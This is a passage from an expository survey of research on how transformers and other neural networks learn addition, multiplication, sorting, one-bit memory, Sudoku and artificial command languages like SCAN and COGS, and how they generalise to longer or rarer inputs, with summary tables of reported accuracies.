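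Carries also move from right to left, opposite to the order in which people write digits. A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the leading digit first, even if that digit depends on a carry from the far right. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes the common remedy of reversing the digits of the inputs and the answer, so that carries move in the order the digits are written.

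Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained networks on sums of up to 19 digits, with the digits in either normal or reversed order. They tested both orders on at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain, up to 20 columns. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at every chain length with reversed digits, but fell to 80% with normal order when the carries ran through all 20 columns.

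### How position codes limit length

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that standard transformers still struggled after training on millions of sums written with their digits reversed. They suspected that the main obstacle was working out which digits belonged in the same column, rather than adding them.

A simple position code numbers every symbol from the start of the text. In a reversed sum of two three-digit numbers, the units digits of the inputs and the answer are the 1st, 5th and 9th symbols. With four-digit numbers, they are the 1st, 6th and 11th. The network therefore has to learn a different alignment for each length. If the first number has at most 20 digits in training, the units digits of the two inputs are at most 21 places apart. A 21-digit first number puts them 22 places apart, and the end of the longer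 problem falls on position codes that training never adjusted.

One earlier remedy put a letter before each digit to mark its column. In 2024, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues used these hints to train a model on sums of up to 40 digits, and it reached over 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums. But results depended heavily on the random seed, ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

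McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the position code, using what they call Abacus embeddings. The position count restarts at each number, so all units digits share one code, all tens digits another, and so on. In training, the count begins at a random value from 1 to 100, so short numbers also train the codes that long numbers need. In testing, it begins at 1.

"Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings" trained models to add numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on longer numbers of up to 100 digits, counting an answer as right only if every digit was. A standard transformer with embeddings that mark each digit's position within its number averaged 92.9%. Accuracy rose to 99.1% in a version that reuses its layers and feeds the problem back in at intermediate steps.

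The scheme limits the length of the numbers the networks can add. A 20-digit number whose count starts at 100 ends at 119, so codes much beyond that remain untrained. The networks worked up to about 120 digits, but going further requires a wider range of starting values in training. They learned addition up to a length their designers chose, and the codes supplied the alignment of columns, which is part of the school method of addition.

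Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built even more of the procedure into a network for nested expressions. Their position code counts brackets to find the innermost parts. The network evaluates those parts, puts the results back into the expression and repeats. After training on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, it was 100% accurate on longer ones in logic and modular arithmetic. The transformer that Yang and colleagues trained on similar arithmetic soon failed beyond its training range. However, the position code works only if every expression is fully bracketed.

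### Addition from 16 digits to 100, and from 3 to 5,000

Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer without positional encodings on two million correctly labelled reversed-addition sums of up to 16 digits. The network then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, trained on its own answers, moved on to 18 digits, and so on. Accuracy was still nearly perfect at 100 digits, although the rule had supplied no labels beyond 16. Each step extended the sums by only about one digit, which is much easier than going from 16 digits to 100 at once.

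This process can also amplify mistakes. With digits in the normal order, performance collapsed after a few rounds. It recovered when the researchers discarded answers that were too short compared with the others, and accuracy then stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. The network's own mistakes did more harm than an equal number of random ones, presumably because they followed a pattern it could learn.

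Papazov and colleagues, who changed both the network and its training data, report the results on the longest inputs. Their small recurrent network occupies one cell of an unlimited grid. At each step it reads the symbol there, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. They trained the network to reproduce what an ordinary program wrote and where it moved as it carried out the school methods for addition and multiplication on the grid. The training data did not include the program's internal state, such as whether it was holding a carry.

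After training on 250 demonstrations of decimal addition with numbers of at most three digits, the best networks added 5,000-digit numbers without error. After 10,000 demonstrations of decimal multiplication with numbers of at most five digits, networks correctly multiplied 1,000-digit numbers. Longer numbers were not tested. The tests included random pairs and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999…9 + 999…9. Some training schedules did not succeed.

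The demonstrations alone did not determine this outcome. Papazov and colleagues constructed false rules for binary arithmetic that match the program on every input within the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. The false rule for addition needs only 14 internal states, while the correct one needs 11. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent the false rules, yet most of their training configurations passed the tests on longer inputs. Their inductive bias evidently favoured the correct rule, but the study doesn't explain why.

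The researchers then extracted a table of states and transitions from trained networks. They used proofs generated by the AI model GPT-6 Astra to show that the extracted procedures add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. The proofs apply to a network itself only if its internal activity never drifts away from the extracted states, an assumption the researchers supported with samples. Such proofs are valuable because testing can't establish in general that a procedure is correct at every length. Papazov and colleagues show that no algorithm can take any two such procedures and compute a length such that, if the two agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

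This is among the strongest evidence of rule recovery for a task with unlimited inputs. But the demonstrations showed every action of a correct procedure, so the result does not show that a network can infer addition from answers alone. A 2017 system by Cai and colleagues had already added 5,000-digit numbers, with a proof of correctness, though its training data also marked where each subprogram began and ended.

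### Why multiplication is harder

In multiplication, each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of input digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. The total for position k is

tₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the position before. The answer's digit is the last digit of tₖ, and the new carry is tₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For two four-digit numbers, position 3 needs the four products a₀b₃, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₃b₀, as well as a carry that depends on six earlier products.

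In 2023, the leading language models could not reliably multiply large numbers. McLeish and colleagues recount that *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3 had difficulty with multiplication even after further training on it, and that GPT-4 struggled even when it wrote out its steps. Some later commercial models do multiply large numbers correctly, but they may be running a program to do it.

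*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined the failure in a small transformer trained on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. A network with six times as many layers did no better.

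The test products were no longer than those in training, so length did not cause the errors. The network was right on only about 1% of the training examples too, which means it had not found a shortcut that fitted them.

Bai and colleagues trained the same small design to do four-digit multiplication in two ways. In the first, the training examples initially included worked steps, and the researchers removed a few more symbols of these steps at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. The final network answered directly with 100% accuracy. In the second, they added a training target that made part of the network predict the total tₖ at each position, and accuracy reached 99%. Inside the first network, they found attention patterns that collected pairs of digits, stored information about their products and retrieved it later. The design could evidently represent four-digit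 multiplication but did not learn it through ordinary training, much as BERT did not learn the forward chaining that it could represent.

Bai and colleagues blame the distance between the digits that have to be combined. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that this distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei multiplied each pair of digits from two binary numbers and placed the product aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j of a grid. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where carries move from one cell to the next. Every cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

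A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six bits. It gave correct products up to 4,096 bits when applied repeatedly. The two explanations are compatible, because Bai and colleagues studied what training finds when the digits are in a line. The grid also performs part of the multiplication by supplying all the digit products in advance. Wei's tests above 16 bits used only 50 random pairs per length, so they might miss a weakness like the Neural GPU's.

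Less drastic changes can also help, at least at a fixed length. Wei cites work by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining training techniques, such as reversing the answer's digits and training on short problems before long ones.

### How small errors compound

A long calculation can fail even if almost every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ.

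| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Dziri and colleagues applied this reasoning to long multiplication, which multiplies one number by each digit of the other and then adds the results. They proved that if each of these multiplications has a fixed chance of error, the chance of a wrong final answer approaches 100% as the numbers get longer, even if the addition is perfect.

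The proof depends on the error rate staying above zero. A network that always chooses its most likely output gives the same output whenever it is in the same state, so its errors are not random. If a procedure involves only a limited number of different situations and the network handles all of them correctly, it will make no errors, however many steps it takes. Papazov and colleagues' network took 50,070,010 steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s, and it made no mistakes. An error rate of one in a million would have produced about 50.

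Small numerical errors can still build up inside a network. Wei's network prevents this by rounding every cell to a whole number after each step. A 4,096-bit multiplication takes about 4,100 steps on a grid of over 33 million cells, so even a tiny error could spoil the answer if it persisted.

Perfect accuracy on single steps is not sufficient either. Wei trained five other networks on the same grid, including transformers, and all reached 100% on single steps in training. Their accuracy fell to zero when they repeated the step on larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, which spreads differently when there are more cells. If so, the step the transformers learned was correct only for grids of the sizes used in training.

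### What worked steps add

In arithmetic, as in deduction, writing out worked steps gives a transformer extra passes through its layers. The steps also improve the training signal, because they show which intermediate values matter. Bai and colleagues' successful networks wrote no steps when tested, so they benefited from the better training signal rather than from extra computation.

A drawback of worked steps is that on longer problems they become longer than any in training. Lee and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits while writing out each partial product and running total. After seven rounds of the self-labelling method also used for addition, the networks' accuracy on pairs of six-digit numbers was only 13.7%. Most wrong answers were too short, and often left out one or more steps.

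Two filters largely solved this problem without relying on known correct answers. One removed answers that were much shorter than the longest in their batch. The other kept an answer only if at least four of five separately trained networks agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the networks became nearly perfect on nine-digit numbers, and on ten-digit numbers with a faster schedule.

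On some tasks, networks do better without worked steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge logical statements, either directly or after writing a proof. They trained the models on statements with proofs of at most median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Writing proofs improved accuracy on the two sets with the most varied statements, where proofs were generally shorter. Direct answers were more accurate on the two narrower sets. The gap reached 50 percentage points on a set of statements about whether a number of pigeons can fit into a smaller number of holes, which had very long proofs.

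The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on deep problems they often failed to finish. The score counted only the final "true" or "false", so the higher accuracy of the models that answered directly doesn't show that they had learned to prove anything. Some correct answers also followed invalid proofs.

The table gives the main results for addition and multiplication. The training length is the length of the longest problems whose labels or demonstrations came from the rule.

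| Study | Task | Training length | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU, 2015 | Binary addition and multiplication | 20 bits | 2,000 bits | No errors on random inputs, but failures on some regular ones |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | Addition with column letters | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98%, but not in every run |
| McLeish and colleagues | Addition | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 92.9% to 99.1% |
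| Lee and colleagues | Addition with self-labelling | 16 digits | 100 digits | Nearly 100% |
| Lee and colleagues | Multiplication with worked steps and self-labelling | 5 digits | 10 digits | Nearly 100% |
| Wei | Binary multiplication on a grid | 6 bits | 4,096 bits | 100% |
| Papazov and colleagues | Decimal addition from demonstrations | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | No errors in the best runs |
| Papazov and colleagues | Decimal multiplication from demonstrations | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | No errors in the best runs |

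### Two algorithms for sorting

A sorting test can use longer numbers than in training, or more of them. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. Abacus embeddings gave 68.6% accuracy when the numbers had up to 30 digits, compared with 55.3% for another position code. Abacus did worse than the other code when the lists had up to 30 numbers, with 9.7% accuracy compared with 21.4%.

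In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) studied longer lists in a simpler setting. Each input was a list of 16 different whole numbers, typically between 1 and 256, and the network had to write them from smallest to largest. The transformers had two layers, though one is enough for this task, with one attention step per layer and no position codes. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All reached perfect accuracy on lists of 16.

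The researchers then removed the second attention step from each trained network. In almost every network, accuracy either stayed at about 100% or fell to about zero. They call the networks that did not need the second step single-stage and the others two-stage. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage ones failed. The Clock and Pizza networks for modular addition also used different methods, but both methods could get every entry of the table right. Here the method affects the answers on longer lists, and ordinary tests on lists of 16 can't show which method a network has learned.

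To continue a sorted list, a network has to find the smallest number in the input that is larger than the one it just wrote. In a single-stage network, attention falls mostly on the right number but also on some slightly larger ones, and later parts of the network seem to choose among them. About 3.6 numbers receive a noticeable share of attention on lists of 16. This rises to 8.7 on lists of 128, compared with 3.1 in the first attention step of the two-stage networks.

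Longer lists have more candidates because their numbers are closer together. A gap is the difference between two neighbours in the sorted list. For K different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. The table applies these formulas to numbers from 1 to 256.

| Length of list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
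| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

The single-stage networks correctly sort random lists of 16, which contain about one gap of 1 on average. The difficulty therefore seems to come from many small gaps together, which are very rare at this length. Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this with shuffled lists of consecutive numbers, which make up fewer than one in 10²² random lists of 16. Single-stage networks could not sort these lists even at the training length, but two-stage networks could. A test set of such lists would expose the weakness without longer inputs.

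In two-stage networks, the first attention step has more influence when the gap to the next number is small, and the second has more when the gap is larger. With the second step removed, most of these networks could still find the next number when the gap was 1, but they could no longer sort whole lists. When the researchers forced the second step to focus on a number they chose, the output changed to that number almost every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first step in the same way had less effect as the gap grew.

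At medium gaps, the two steps appear to work together. The first seems to give a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second searches between the current number and that limit. Gatmiry and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis supported by their interventions. The second step focused on the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

Small changes to the starting weights determined which algorithm emerged. With numbers from 1 to 128 and random starting weights of equal size in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to all 100, while making the first layer's 20% larger instead reduced it to none. The researchers suggest that the layer with larger weights develops first, so a first layer with larger weights may solve the task before the second becomes useful.

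When the researchers varied the number of values that represent each position, all the networks with 32 values learned the better, two-stage algorithm and none with 80 did, so more capacity did not favour it. Sorting has a short program that works at every length. One theory takes this as a sign that transformers will extend sorting to longer inputs, but having such a program did not ensure that a given network would.

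For finding the minimum of a list, the pattern reversed, and single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The lists in this task could contain repeated numbers. Two-stage networks handled some kinds of repetition better but failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage networks had the opposite strengths. A third task, paying out a sum with the largest coins first, resembled sorting, though the networks did not divide so neatly into two groups. Whether using the second layer helps therefore depends on whether the inputs it handles well become common in longer lists.

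The sorting failure also depends on the networks' very simple design. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, which can focus on different numbers at the same time, all the networks worked on lists longer than those in training, even with only one layer.

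## Errors on rare inputs: one-bit memory and nearly finished Sudokus

Some sorting networks failed on lists with many small gaps, which ordinary tests at the training length almost never include. Two other studies found similar failures on inputs that look easy. In one, a network had to remember a single bit, and in the other, a network trained on much harder Sudokus had to fill in the last empty cells of a puzzle.

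### A task with one bit of memory

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores a 0 or a 1 until a new value replaces it. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, turned it into a task for networks that read sequences. Each sequence consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction "w" (write) stores its bit, and "i" (ignore) changes nothing. After "r" (read), the network has to give the stored bit. For example:

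w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r ?

The answer is 0, because the last write stored a 0 and the two later 1s follow ignore instructions.

Each sequence had 512 symbols, making up 256 instructions, and started with a write and ended with a read. In training, each of the other instructions had an 80% probability of being an ignore, 10% of being a write and 10% of being a read. Liu and colleagues tested the networks on new sequences of this kind and on two out-of-distribution sets, a sparse one with 98% ignores and a dense one with 10%. In both sets, the rest were split equally between writes and reads.

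Any valid sequence can occur in training, but some are extremely rare. Each earlier read is followed by the stored bit, so a network only has to look back to the latest write or read. The chance that 50 instructions in a row are all ignores is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, in training and 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, in the sparse set. Dense sequences contain about 115 writes each, compared with about 26 in training, although they look easier because the stored bit usually appears just before the read.

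### Perfect scores on the ordinary test

The main transformer had six layers and 19 million weights and was trained on 160,000 sequences. Transformers of many sizes got all 26,508 reads in the ordinary test right, except for a few that had not trained properly. On the sparse and dense sets, with about 350,000 reads each, the transformers made occasional errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches.

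The error rate varied widely between transformers that differed only in their starting weights or random training data. It also rose and fell during a single training run while performance on ordinary sequences stayed flat. A small recurrent network called an LSTM, with 133,000 weights and a twentieth as many training sequences, made no errors in any of 100 runs. An LSTM carries the stored bit forward from one symbol to the next, whereas a transformer has to find it again at every read.

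A network can get a perfect score on the ordinary test and still get many reads wrong in the sparse set. Suppose a network got a read wrong whenever the 50 instructions before it were all ignores. It would still have about a 74% chance of a perfect score on the ordinary test, but would fail on about 31% of the reads in the sparse set. The real transformers did much better than this hypothetical network on sparse sequences. Their errors were spread over many distances from the last write, so no simple cut-off describes when they fail.

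### Proposed causes and remedies

A two-layer transformer can represent the flip-flop rule, so the errors come from the solutions that training produces. Liu and colleagues reject the explanation that the transformers used only the most recent instructions, because the transformers were usually right even when the last write was far away and also made errors on dense sequences.

They propose two other causes. The first is dilution. Attention gives every position some weight, so many irrelevant positions can together outweigh the right one. If the right position's score is s higher than that of each of n others, its share of the attention is

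eˢ / (eˢ + n)

With s = 5, this share is 94% when n is 10 but only 37% when n is 250.

The second is difficulty choosing between several writes. The network has to attend to the latest one, which requires combining each symbol's identity with its position. Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer transformer and showed that its attention can concentrate on the wrong write unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

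Their experiments suggest that dilution is not the whole explanation. When they penalized transformers during training for spreading attention over many positions, errors fell by about a factor of ten. But some of these transformers focused sharply on a wrong write, such as the first one in the sequence.

Other remedies also helped partially. During training, randomly blanking half the numbers that represent each symbol cut errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold. More training on ordinary sequences reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones. Larger networks were not consistently better.

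Training on a mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense sequences worked best by far. Only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors, even though the test sequences were now of the same kinds as the training sequences. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in all and found no other remedy that fully eliminated the errors.

### Later versions of attention

In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) repeated the flip-flop tests with nine versions of attention. The table shows results for six of them, averaged over four runs. A sequence counts as correct only if every read in it is right.

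| How the network handles position | Ordinary | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position code | 100% | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Learned code for each position | 100% | 27.4% | 90.6% |
| Learned adjustment for each distance | 100% | 41.2% | 70.5% |
| Rotary code | 100% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Influence that fades with distance | 100% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Threshold Relative Attention | 100% | 100% | 100% |

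The lowest score makes the network's errors look more frequent than they were. A dense sequence has about 115 reads, so a network that got each read right with probability 94.5% would complete only about 0.15% of such sequences without error.

All nine versions were perfect on ordinary sequences, so that test could not have identified the best one. Opper and colleagues attribute the failures to the way attention usually combines content and position. Attention adds a score for what a symbol is to a separate score for its distance, and training balances the two for the usual distances. At unusual distances, the position score can give too much weight to an irrelevant symbol.

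Threshold Relative Attention first discards every position with a low content score, then measures distance by counting only the remaining positions. If only writes remain, the latest write is always the nearest, whether 5 or 200 ignore instructions follow it. The perfect scores support this explanation, but four runs is a small sample for a fault that varied so much between Liu and colleagues' runs.

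### Sudokus with one empty cell

A Sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid in which every row, every column and each of nine 3-by-3 boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. The printed digits allow only one solution, which an ordinary program can compute. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a network with 27 million weights that learns to solve these puzzles from examples. It repeatedly updates an internal state z, using the same function F and the puzzle x each time:

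zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, x)

The model can output a complete grid after every step, and normally takes at most 16 steps. It trained on altered copies of 1,000 very hard puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme collection. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that these puzzles have about 56 empty cells each. The model solved 55.0% of the test puzzles.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave this model nearly finished puzzles, made by blanking one row or one cell of a complete grid. The model reached and kept the correct answer on only about 75% of them. Often it found the solution within a few steps and then replaced it with a wrong one. Sometimes it was wrong at every step even though only one cell was empty and the answer was the digit missing from that cell's row. The design does not force the model to keep the printed digits, so it could change those too.

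To save computation, training adjusts the weights through only one step at a time. The mathematical justification for this partly relies on the assumption that the model stops changing its state once it has found the solution. The assumption held on the hard test puzzles, where later steps did not change a correct answer. Ren and Liu argue that the model had too little training on easier puzzles to learn the same stability on them.

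Nearly finished Sudokus, like the dense flip-flop sequences, are easy for anyone applying the rule but differ from most or all of the training examples.

Ren and Liu fixed this by adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random selection of the empty cells filled in. The model then solved the nearly finished puzzles and kept its answers. Accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose only from 55.0% to 59.9%, so the average showed little sign of the fault or the fix.

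Puzzles with one empty cell are not hard to learn when they appear in training. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports that a small language model trained on 1,000 of them solved 99.6% of new ones in at least one of 32 attempts. The same model trained on 1,000 ordinary Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved none of 256.

Instability can also lower the model's overall test accuracy. Ren and Liu identify it as the main cause of the model's failures on a related task, finding the shortest path through ordinary test mazes.

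### How accuracy reached 96.9%

Ren and Liu raised accuracy on the hard puzzles further by running the model several times and taking a majority vote among the runs that reported an answer. To vary the runs, they swapped digits throughout the puzzle, for example changing every 3 to a 7 and every 7 to a 3, and then translated the answer back. They also used ten versions of the model saved at different points in the second half of training.

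| Method | Original training | With easier copies in training |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Vote over saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Vote over swapped digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both kinds of vote | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Swapping digits does not change a Sudoku's logic, so a network that had recovered the rule would solve a puzzle equally well however its digits were swapped. The rise from 55.0% to 73.2% shows that this model did not, even though its training had included puzzles altered in this way. Similarly, the vote over saved versions of the model shows that versions with similar average accuracy solved different puzzles.

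### Whether the model is guessing

Ren and Liu conclude that the model's behaviour resembles guessing more than reasoning. Its error falls smoothly from step to step when averaged over many puzzles. But on a single hard puzzle, the error usually stays level for many steps and then drops abruptly to zero, or never reaches it. While the error is level, the model's state often stays near a wrong grid that breaks few of the Sudoku rules. In one example, the number of violations rose slightly and then fell to zero as the state moved from such a grid to the solution. Ren and Liu do not claim that the model works by minimising violations. They also note that extra attempts help it greatly, as one would expect of guessing.

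Blind guessing would almost never succeed, since there are 9⁵⁶, or about 3 × 10⁵³, ways to fill 56 empty cells. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe the same model's method as step-by-step refinement that takes account of the rules. They found that copying a later internal state into an earlier step slightly improved accuracy, which suggests that the state accumulates useful information.

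Other parts of their evidence are weaker. The steady fall in wrong cells they report is an average over puzzles, which can hide sudden changes in individual ones. They could predict rule violations from the internal state with about 88% accuracy, but removing the signals they used for this did no more damage than removing random ones.

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller successor, on 1,000 hard puzzles. One version had solved 59.2% of them after the usual 16 steps and 87.5% after 512, so many apparent failures were puzzles the model had not yet finished. Solutions still tended to arrive suddenly. In 99.3% of the puzzles solved after step 16, the part of the state that represents the answer changed more at the solving step than at any earlier one. Of the 875 solved puzzles, 859 stayed solved from then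 on, and the model lost the solutions to the other 16 but recovered them by the end.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fairly be said to guess, if guessing means settling on a plausible grid without reliably checking it. Conventional solvers also guess, in that they try a digit and go back if it leads to a contradiction. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that one such solver backtracked as many as 289 times on a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. But a conventional solver recognises contradictions and works through every alternative, so it is guaranteed to find the solution, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is not.

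Later methods add some of this search from outside the network. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) left a trained Tiny Recursive Model unchanged, but restarted it with tentative digits inserted into the puzzle and also ran it on equivalent versions of the puzzle. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 99.70%, or to 99.94% when a program checked candidate answers against the rules. At 99.70% accuracy, about 1,270 of the 422,786 test puzzles would still be solved incorrectly.

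A model's uncertainty can help identify its errors. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026) used random variation to raise a fixed model's accuracy from 85.9% to 98.0%. When the researchers set aside the tenth of test puzzles with the least certain predicted digits, all the remaining answers were correct.

Changes to training can also make correct answers easier to reach. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a model from random starting states and added noise to its steps. With many more steps and repeated restarts, it reached 99.8%, although Shi and colleagues measured 98.8% for the same method. An ordinary 64-layer network, which does not repeat its steps, scored 2.6%.

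The test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme have many empty cells, so high scores on them don't show whether these newer models can reliably fill in one missing digit. Krishna and colleagues provide some evidence from an easier set of puzzles, reporting that the Tiny Recursive Model solved most of them within its first few steps.

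## New combinations of known words: artificial command languages

The flip-flop transformers made errors on sequences that were possible but rare in training. Artificial languages let researchers withhold a whole class of inputs while still showing the network every word and rule. This tests compositional generalization directly, because the withheld inputs contain only familiar parts.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a widely used language of this kind, called SCAN. Its commands use 13 English words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. The six possible actions are WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

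### How SCAN turns a command into actions

Five rules cover the language:

1. "Walk", "look", "run" and "jump" each produce one action, and "turn left" and "turn right" each produce one turn.
2. "Left" or "right" after a verb adds a turn before the action, so "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP.
3. "Opposite" adds two turns before the action, while "around" produces a turn and the action four times over.
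4. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them.
5. "And" joins two phrases in the order written, while "after" puts the second phrase first.

Take the command "look opposite right twice after jump left". By rule 5, "jump left" comes first and gives LTURN JUMP. "Look opposite right" gives RTURN RTURN LOOK, and "twice" repeats it. The full answer is

LTURN JUMP RTURN RTURN LOOK RTURN RTURN LOOK

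A command can contain at most one "and" or "after", so the language is finite. Rules 1 to 3 produce 34 phrases. Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" gives 2 × 102² = 20,808 commands, and the 102 phrases on their own bring the total to 20,910.

### Withholding commands at random, by verb and by length

Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network. The table gives the average accuracy of the best design on each test.

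| Commands withheld from training | What the test requires | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | Joining familiar phrases in new pairs | 99.8% |
| All uses of "turn left" except by itself | Combining a known command with known modifiers | 90.3% |
| All uses of "jump" except by itself | The same, for a verb whose action appears nowhere else | 1.2% |
| All commands that need 24 to 48 actions | Producing longer sequences than any in training | 20.8% |

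The random test is easy. A network trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. Even with 2% of the commands in training, the training set contained every phrase without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test, about eight times each on average.

The "jump" test contains 7,706 commands. Anyone who knew the grammar could carry them all out after learning that "jump" means JUMP. But the training data don't establish that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does, and Lake and Baroni concede that a network might lack evidence for this, so they added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining test commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks gradually learned to use the verb, whereas a learner that had recovered the rules would only need to find out which kind of word it was.

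The training data also included "turn left" only by itself, but its action, LTURN, appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether this matters by redefining "jump" to mean WALK. A transformer then handled the withheld commands almost perfectly, so most of the difficulty was in producing an action in sequences where it had never appeared during training.

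The networks reached high accuracy on "turn left" without recovering the rule. In a typical run, one network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, found a similar failure on a simpler rule. Their networks perfectly distinguished sequences like "la di la" from sequences like "la di di" when these were made of training symbols, but were at chance on new symbols. The input units for the new symbols had never been active in training, so their weights had never been adjusted. The untrained weights can't be the whole explanation, because the networks were also at chance in a related test in which every symbol had appeared in training.

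Networks failed the length test partly because they stopped too early, as networks also did in arithmetic on longer inputs. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

### New words and new sentence structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary English. They generated sentences from a grammar and trained networks to translate them into logical formulas. The formula for "A cat smiled" is

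cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

It means that x₁ is a cat and x₁ smiles in event x₂. The numbers are word positions in the sentence, counted from zero.

The test set has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences of each. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a structure that occurred in training only with other words. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). In the other three kinds, the structure itself is new. One uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"), although they are only objects in training. The other two nest phrases or clauses more deeply than in training.

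Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary held-out sentences but averaged 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Accuracy was at or near zero on all three kinds of combination that involved new structures. A transformer five times as large did no better.

According to *ReCOGS* (2023), incidental details of the notation strongly affect these scores. In "The cake on the table burned", "cake" is word 1, counting from zero, but in training no noun that early in a sentence has a phrase like "on the table" attached. Adding filler words such as "um" and reordering some sentences breaks this pattern. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, recount that these changes raised accuracy on subjects with such phrases from 0% to 20.5%. The notation explains some of the failure, but most of it remained after the changes.

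### The systematicity argument

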